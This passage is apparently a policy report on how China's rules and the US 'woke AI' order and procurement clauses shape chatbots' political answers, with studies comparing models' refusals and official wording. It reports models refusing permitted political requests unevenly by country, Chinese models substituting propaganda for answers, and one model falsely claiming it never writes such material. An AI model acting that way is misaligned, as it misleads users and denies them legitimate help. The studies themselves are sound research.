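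A four-month campaign followed in 2026. Its first stage targeted platforms with weak filters and developers that had not filed their models. Regulators took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. They also removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu, another large developer, built a model to check conversations in which a user's intention changes after several harmless messages. Huawei's app store began checking whether AI apps had completed their filings.

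These numbers are weak evidence about political censorship. The official notice on the second stage, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes typical cases, including fake disaster footage, videos that imitate celebrities, AI parodies of classic novels and chatbot characters with pornographic content. None of these cases involves a chatbot's answer to a political question. The notice also reports that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie vetted their training text and strictly limited forbidden output. Perhaps developers prevent most political answers before the CAC sees them, or perhaps the CAC handles such cases privately.

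The legal basis has changed little since 2023. Separate interim measures for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the CAC has since accepted the first filing it lists in that category. A general AI law is still only planned. The state planning agency said in July that it would speed up the legislation, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026). The agency repeated this promise on 3 November and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. A new law could change the filing process without affecting what chatbots can discuss, because the content bans in article 4 largely repeat bans in other laws.

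### Open weights and users abroad

Article 2 applies the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and researchers that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A developer that only published its parameters, or sold access only to foreigners, would seem to be exempt. The Measures are therefore narrower than Pan and Xu describe when they write that every Chinese model needs government approval before release. An exempt company in China is still subject to the country's other laws on speech and security.

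The rules apply based on where a service operates, so foreign companies must also comply if they want mainland users. Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a November headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Under article 20, the CAC can have other authorities block a service from abroad that breaks the rules. An American developer with no mainland users loses nothing by ignoring the Measures, so they give it no reason to change its main model.

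China's rules make it less attractive for developers to train a restricted model for the mainland and a freer one for everyone else. The 90% test applies to the model's direct output, so the restrictions have to be in the parameters, and they stay there if the developer publishes the model. Because the model is tested in every language it supports, the restrictions probably also affect its English answers. TC260-003 also requires a company that builds a public service on someone else's model to choose one that the CAC has on file. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open-weight model therefore has a commercial reason to publish the compliant version.

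Neither standard explains how a developer should control downloaded copies of its model. The closest provision requires providers of models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone, to include a keyword filter and update it whenever the device is online. A phone maker with an update channel can do this. But someone in Berlin who downloads a model's parameters receives no such updates and can retrain the model. The Measures don't prohibit this as long as the result isn't offered to the public in mainland China.

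## What the United States order against "woke AI" requires of vendors

The United States government influences chatbots' political answers mainly as a customer, and no federal regulator approves those answers before the public can use a chatbot. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, limits which language models federal agencies may buy. According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), the order was the government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The order is short, and most of a vendor's duties were set later, in a memorandum from the White House budget office and in individual agencies' contract clauses.

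### The text of the order

Trump justified the order by saying that AI becomes less accurate when developers build ideological agendas into it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual American term for efforts to include people from disadvantaged groups and treat them fairly. It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

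The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Another declined to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone even if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

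Agencies may buy only models that developers built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking*: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality*: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

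The word "intentionally" narrows the ban on built-in judgments. Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI scholars saw no proof that anyone had deliberately designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. A developer has not clearly broken this rule if its model leans left because of its training text, or because the people who rated its answers liked that tone. The model might still not count as a "neutral" tool, so it is unclear how far the order covers the left-of-centre lean that researchers have measured.

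The exception for judgments the user asks for is straightforward, but the one for judgments the user can find out about is odder. The order tells the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. A developer could therefore argue that it may keep a model's political lean as long as it publishes the instructions that produce it. An agency could reply that the model is still manipulating its answers in favour of a dogma, which the order forbids in the sentence before the exception.

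Each new contract must require the model to comply with the order. If an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of use. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a competitor can't use it to sue an agency for buying a biased model.

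Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to private customers. But at the signing he urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) notes that the government buys so much that its terms could affect the whole industry.

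### The budget office's memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to write guidance for agencies and took 141. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated both Principles but left out the words "such as DEI". The memorandum, numbered M-26-04 and dated 11 December 2025, turns a demand about a model's behaviour largely into a demand for paperwork. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for:

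- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the Principles

Large developers already write most of these for their other customers. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum level of detail, and what vendors supply varies a lot. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card and that the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

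An agency can ask for more information if it thinks the planned use requires it, for example when the public will talk to the chatbot directly. It can request the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test uses *prompt pairs*, two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for a speech in favour of gun control and one for a speech against it. If the model writes the first speech but lectures the user instead of writing the second, it has treated the two sides unequally.

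Agencies can also ask which parts of the training took place outside the United States, and what the vendor changed to comply with another government's regulations. The second question would cover restrictions that a Chinese developer trained into a model to pass the CAC's tests, as well as changes made to comply with European law. The memorandum provides for disclosure of such changes but does not forbid them. The contract requirements do not apply to models that an agency downloads under a free open-source licence, though Vought tells agencies to check these models before use.

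Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which lets them end the contract over a breach. They are to do so when a vendor refuses to correct the breach, so one biased answer would not be enough. Agencies have to add the terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the Principles to them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report violations. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB extends it, but the order itself has no expiry date.

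### A strict version from the Energy Department

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May 2026, is a far-reaching application of this guidance. Its model clause requires that a system's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user explicitly requests a particular perspective.

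This clause is stricter than the order. It applies to the model's default behaviour, whatever the developer intended, and has no exception for a lean that the vendor has disclosed. It also doesn't mention DEI, so on paper a model that favoured conservative positions would violate it just as much as one that favoured progressive ones.

The contractor has to test for political bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. It must tell the department in advance about changes likely to affect neutrality, and describe its system prompts on request. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at its own expense. A contractor that ignores a written notice may lose payment for the affected work, receive a negative evaluation in the records agencies consult for later contracts, and finally have its contract terminated.

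The clause applies only when AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, the department has excluded its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run its national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research.

### Three versions of the General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use, so its standard terms apply to many vendors. It published a first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026, along with an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of such contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

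The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and dropped the order's exceptions for judgments that the user requests or can find out about. The government could test the system at any time with its own questions and did not have to show them to the vendor, so a vendor could fail a neutrality test without learning what the questions were.

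Two other terms went well beyond the order. Agencies would receive a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a task on the basis of the vendor's own policies. The law firm Baker Botts linked these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused similar conditions. It also saw a tension between the ban on refusals and the duty to be truthful, since a vendor might have a discretionary policy of instructing its model to decline questions when it has no reliable information.

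GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares with the earlier one. GSA removed the reference to DEI and limited the licence to the purposes of each contract. It kept the Principles, but vendors would get written notice, an explanation and time to correct the problem before they had to pay decommissioning costs.

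Vendors were still unhappy. GSA received more than 75 comments by its August deadline (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and objected to being responsible for models it doesn't control. A contractors' association wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

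GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect before the full rulemaking process. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if they handle government data.

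*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most of the language on the Principles, including the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that responds factually, gives priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. This is close to the order's definition of truth-seeking, but the obligation is weaker. The policy addresses neutrality only indirectly, by allowing the government to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and by requiring vendors to report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias.

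| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, DEI not named | No separate duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, after notice and time to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order |

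Vendors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles, as Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Vendors have to look them up in the order or the memorandum.

GSA can't repeal a presidential order, so agencies still have to buy models that comply with both Principles. The final clause is hard to reconcile with the order's instruction to put that requirement in every contract. In practice, a vendor's duties now depend on the buyer. A vendor could have to meet the Energy Department's full neutrality requirement under one contract and only make reasonable efforts at accuracy for the same model under another.

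### The Pentagon

The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance describes compliance as mandatory and provides three templates. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects how much the vendor must disclose. The second has standard wording for requesting the disclosure documents from vendors, and the third has wording for the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the language to the purchase and its risks, so the requirements may differ even within the Pentagon.

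Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department in January not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes its policy director, Mark Dalton, who asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the January strategy, also criticizes it for making "model objectivity" a main purchasing standard without defining it.

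Separate rules apply to systems exempt from the order. According to Crowell & Moring, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs officials, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies on AI in national security.

### Enforcement so far

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". In March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration had not yet imposed any. Her organisation and others had complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, yet the government kept expanding its use. The October reports by Will and Harper on the newest contract terms do not mention a contract that an agency refused or ended under the order, though an agency could have passed over a biased model without announcing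 it. Anthropic lost its place in GSA's catalogue, but according to Baker Botts this was because it refused to accept the Pentagon's terms of use, which are separate from the Principles.

The largest vendors also had contracts before the new terms existed. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged $1 under a contract that ran until August 2026. At these prices, threatening to withhold payment gives an agency no leverage, and capping decommissioning costs at 25% of the contract price would limit them to about ten cents per agency under xAI's deal.

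In the earlier decision rule, G, the value of the contract, then comes almost entirely from the hope of larger contracts later. That hope may be worth a lot to a developer, and it gives the administration influence without formal enforcement, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with its future customer may adjust its model without waiting for a notice.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

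Many critics doubt that vendors can know whether they comply. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, considers neutrality a worthy aim but says it does not translate into concrete, enforceable policy. Commenting on GSA's final text, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing models for bias is reasonable, but that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and that an official could declare almost anything ideological.

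Prompt pairs are a partial reply, because they test something fairly definite. If a developer asks its model for 100 speeches praising politicians of one party and 100 matching speeches for the other, and the model writes 96 and 81, that is good evidence of unequal treatment. But the order, the memorandum and the Energy Department's clause don't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth. An accurate answer about whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election puts one political viewpoint at a disadvantage. The order's truth-seeking principle requires that answer, while a literal reading of the Energy Department's clause forbids it. A sensible official would presumably accept the accurate answer, but the clause doesn't explain how to separate disputed facts from disputed values.

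Hickok overstates the problem when she doubts that the truth-seeking principle can work because language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. A model with a search tool can check a claim against documents, and Vought says agencies may ask about features that make a model cite its sources. Her point that vendors assess themselves is stronger, since they choose most of the tests, write the summaries, and often receive the complaints about their own products. It helps a little that OMB requires agency staff to also have a way to report violations and that GSA may run its own tests, but neither measure guarantees that an independent expert examines the model.

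Self-assessment matters more under the United States order than under the Chinese rules, because the order has no pass mark. An American vendor can report its results honestly and leave the agency to decide whether they count as a failure.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the Constitution stops the government from suppressing speech because of its viewpoint. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, argues in a story carried by Jewish World Review that the order itself is not neutral, since it rules out certain left-leaning ideas but no right-leaning ones. Imposing that preference on private companies' products could lead to a First Amendment challenge, depending on how agencies do so. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues more broadly that companies would in reality have to conform to the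 administration's ideology.

The main defence of the order is that a government may choose what it buys. *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who concluded that the order is probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, though imperfectly expressed. An agency that needs a tool to summarise letters from the public, for example, has an obvious interest in one that favours neither party. MLex accepts that the government can send a message through its spending, but adds that this power may let it influence speech that the Constitution protects.

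Much depends on whether the terms cover more than the product the agency receives. An agency that asks for a neutral assistant for its own staff is specifying a purchase, but one that rejects a company because the company's consumer chatbot explains systemic racism sympathetically is using the contract to influence what everyone else reads. The order allows either approach because it concerns how developers built the model, which they usually sell to everyone. The Energy Department's clause is safer in this respect because it covers only systems provided under the contract.

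The later texts have removed some of the grounds for objection. OMB left DEI out of its memorandum, GSA dropped it in June, and the final GSA clause no longer requires neutrality by name. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Will that officials now have less opportunity to use the clause as a political weapon, though an official could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor. But the order has not changed, and a vendor guessing what the administration wants can still read the order's list of objectionable concepts.

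### How the order differs from Chinese law

The Chinese and United States governments both want to influence chatbots' political answers and leave most of the work to developers, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Chatbot services for the public in mainland China | Models that federal agencies buy |
| Specificity | 31 listed risks, with minimum numbers of test questions and pass marks | Two principles, with no pass mark |
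| When a user requests a slanted answer | Bans on content still apply | The order allows it |
| Heaviest sanction | Suspension of the service, or prosecution | Loss of the contract, plus decommissioning costs |

An American developer that dislikes the terms can decline federal business and keep its other customers, whereas a Chinese developer must accept the CAC's terms to lawfully offer its chatbot to the mainland public. A critic quoted by MarketBeat called the American method softer but still coercive. That seems fair for a company that depends on government contracts, but the order puts much less pressure on a company that has few.

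The Chinese rules also differ from the American order in content. They forbid particular claims about the state, so a model that follows them withholds information from every user. The American order requires accuracy and balance by default, which a model could provide without refusing any questions. The reference to DEI is the exception, because it is directed against certain ideas and could lead a cautious vendor to avoid them.

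A vendor may not have to retrain its model for an American agency, whereas a developer has to train the Chinese restrictions into the model itself. GSA's March draft provided for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the Energy Department's clause lets a contractor correct bias by changing the configuration. A vendor could meet such terms by adding a few sentences to the system prompt of a government version, without changing its public chatbot. In July 2025, Michigan Public reported a prediction that companies might offer "anti-woke" versions to win federal business. Outsiders would have trouble confirming that a company had done so because, as Hickok notes, the public can't see what the government versions contain or how they perform in tests.

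## Tests that put the same political questions to different chatbots

Public chatbots are easier to check than government versions because anyone can put the same questions to several of them and compare the answers. Most of these comparisons concern China, where the law gives the clearest reason to expect a difference.

### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2). They added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025, and the other seven models date from 2023.

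Every question asks the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. Pan and Xu took these subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The list includes the Tiananmen protests, the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and mass detentions in Xinjiang, but also Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

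Each model received every question once per conversation, in random order, over 100 conversations (Ernie Bot allowed fewer). An answer counted as a refusal if it was under about 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". "I do not know" also counted, so the refusal figures may include answers from models that lacked the information.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. A hundred answers to one question are not independent, so Pan and Xu treated the 145 questions as their units of analysis. Even then, ChatGLM's 10% is clearly above the rate for GPT-3.5, which never refused.

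BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies and historical events. Refusals by the other Chinese models followed much the same order. This fits the narrow, topic-specific restriction that the Chinese rules encourage. But the boundaries can be odd, as when DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

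### Wrong answers

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning that they left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. Only two of the four Chinese models were clearly less accurate than the GPT models. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, and Ernie Bot's rate was about 12 percentage points above GPT-3.5's. The rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%.

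BaiChuan's low figure may be misleading, because a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to be wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it did give were wrong. The automatic grading agreed with human graders only 83% of the time, so small differences mean little.

The inaccurate answers were of three kinds:

- *Refutation* disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one.
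- *Avoidance* leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet according to law.
- *Fabrication* invents something. One model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Fabrication is the weakest evidence of censorship, because language models also invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data. The other two are harder to explain by a lack of training data, because the answers contain official phrases that the model must have learned somewhere.

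Answer length adds little to the comparison. The Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. But DeepSeek's remaining answers were about as long as GPT-4's, at roughly 400 characters, and much of the gap comes from GPT-4o's very long answers.

### Could something other than the rules explain the gap?

Chinese models are trained partly on Chinese text that was already censored, so they may contain little information about a banned protest. Their developers may also have different customers, less money or worse hardware.

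To check the effect of censored training text, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English with every model except Ernie Bot. If the missing Chinese text were the only cause, the Chinese models should have done about as well as the American ones in English. All the models refused somewhat less in English, but the drop was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The test is good but imperfect, because a model trained mainly on Chinese text may also lack information when it answers in English.

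To check whether customers or technical ability explained the gap between Chinese and American models, Pan and Xu used the 30 of their 145 questions that they judged less sensitive, such as those on the 1911 Revolution, the charity law and Mao. A badly funded or unusually cautious developer's model should do worse on these too, but the gap was much smaller. Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of questions by checking that Baidu's censored search engine had information on each subject. Those subjects are therefore also better covered in Chinese text, and the comparison cannot completely distinguish the effects of a ban from those of a lack of knowledge. Together with the English results, though, it makes deliberate restriction the most likely main cause.

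The tested version of ChatGLM predates the August 2023 rules, and it refused much less than the Chinese models released afterwards. This hints that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which could explain its openness just as well.

Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that the rules caused the refusals. They observed existing models at particular times and did not have two models that differed only in whether the rules applied to them. Training text and engineering choices could each explain part of the gap.

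### Has refusal given way to official wording?

Early reports on DeepSeek mostly criticized its refusal to discuss Tiananmen or Xinjiang. By February 2026, two new reports described Chinese models that answered with pro-Beijing narratives, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026).

The best evidence for this change comes from *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which examined both refusals and content in the same recent models. The study, by the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of questions about China to models from several countries. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, but they could also criticize China. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

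In the study's main ranking of 25 models, the six most favourable to China are all Chinese, and the least favourable is Grok 4.7. Between them, Chinese and non-Chinese models overlap. The South Korean Solar Pro 4 ranks as more favourable than four Chinese models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon as more favourable than the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro. Ozerov counts an answer as favourable if it agrees with an official position or describes the government positively, so a true statement can raise a model's score.

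The United States government also tests for official wording. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compares each answer with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points and calculates the average share of them that the answers support. In an evaluation CAISI published in December 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to a DeepSeek model from May of that year, but 7% in English. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, although a bare refusal would presumably score zero.

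These evaluations do not show a trend. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, earlier reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. CAISI then enlarged its set of questions, and warns that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it published results on ability and cost but no political score. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, which is a reason to check whether other evaluators find the same result.

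*Model Audit* independently tested V4 Pro with 828 prompts about the leaders, institutions and politics of six countries, and the model refused 22.5% of them. When it did answer in English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the official term.

Chinese official wording can replace answers even about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Communist Party of China.

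In 551 of the 5,760 English answers, or about 10%, material about China displaced much or all of the answer. How often this happened depended on the subject of the question and hardly at all on the country it asked about. The models handled questions about food and geography well, but on political opposition Kimi failed 69% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek V3.2. On the ten worst subjects, the average failure rate across the four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. Taiwan was an exception, since even a question about its national cuisine could produce a statement that Taiwan belongs to China.

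CEIAS asked each question once and had Claude grade the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own system prompts. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the same slogans appeared across models and countries, so the hosting companies probably didn't cause them.

Other recent tests combine refusals and official wording in one figure:

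- The company Interpretic AI repeated Pan and Xu's questions with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that another language model judged 98 of 113 answers on sensitive subjects to be censored. Interpretic publishes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed, so it has an interest in a high number, and it does not name the model that did the grading.
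- The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive subjects. They gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).
- Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in 60% of cases. Their examples of false claims include "Taiwan is a part of China", which is a position in a dispute over sovereignty more than a factual error.

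Chinese chatbots have partly replaced refusals with official wording, with DeepSeek as the main exception. The change is probably smaller than the headlines suggest, because Pan and Xu had already found evasive official answers in the older models they tested. Measuring it properly would require asking successive versions of the same model the same questions and grading all the answers the same way.

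Official wording in a chatbot's answer can be worse for users than a refusal, because after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* calls the use of such wording "information guidance", after the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion. In Estonian tests, DeepSeek responded to a question about the Bucha atrocities in Ukraine by volunteering that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue, according to underreportedchina's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. Users who didn't recognise this as official wording might take it for background information.

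### The Oversight Board's protest flyers

American models also decline some political requests, and their refusals can follow the laws of countries where neither the developer nor the user is based. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models for this, including one of Meta's. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and a trust that Meta funded pays for it.

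In March 2026 the Board asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical limericks criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board wrote the requests in English, sent them from Australia and switched off the hosting companies' optional filters. It counted a flattering poem as a refusal.

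On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. After adjusting for the model, country and target, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27. It is probably this wide because there were only ten countries, but even the lower end is a sizeable effect.

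The average hides large differences between models, as these eight show:

| Model | Developer | Refused, freer countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
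| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 was equally cautious about everyone, a different norm from Llama's. Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's short name for version 4.5) wrote all five flyers it was asked for against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes claimed that it never wrote such material about any political leader, which was untrue.

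Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick the Board requested. But when the Board asked for arguments and satirical poems in favour of violence, Grok declined 89% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 61% of those about the freer ones. No other model showed a meaningful difference between the two groups of countries on this task.

You could not pick out the Chinese models from the refusal rates in the table. DeepSeek's two models refused about as often as Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro, while the rates for Google's two models differed by 30 percentage points on the restrictive countries. *Model Audit* found something similar with its questions about six countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of those prompts, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

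Chinese and American models differed again when the Board asked for opinions about China. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56, compared with 2% of 60 for Grok 4 Fast and 3% of 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. Some Chinese and American models therefore share a norm against writing a flyer but differ in whether they defend the Chinese government.

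### Censorship-by-proxy, or concern for the user?

The Board calls this effect *censorship-by-proxy*, meaning that a model applies a government's speech restrictions to people that government has no power over. Someone who wants to protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government breaks no Australian law, but may get less help from the model than someone protesting against the British government. Developers who build products on the model may pass on the restriction without noticing.

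A country's rule may become a norm of foreign models without the Brussels effect, which depends on companies wanting access to a market. That motive might apply to Thailand or Turkey, but it explains little about OpenAI and China, where the authorities began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. The models may have learned the restrictions from their training text, or developers may have taught them a general caution that applies most strongly to countries with harsh laws. The Board also notes that all six developers tell users to obey local laws, but it could not determine the cause from the answers alone.

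The pattern could arise without a secret political aim. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, writing as a member of the Board, suggests that inadequate checking by developers could explain many of the effects. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the effect the Board measured with a proposal from the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission worries that companies secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons, a premise Calvert considers speculative.

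A kinder interpretation is that the refusals are meant to protect people. Every flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was in Australia. A sensible person might hesitate to help a stranger in Bangkok make a flyer that could put them in prison.

Several results fit this interpretation. Most models refused to write flyers, which people hand out in public, more often than limericks. The Board also asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for the freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and usually cited human rights, yet it tended to say that there were no good reasons to protest against one. Its answers seem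 to reflect the danger to the user more than support for the government.

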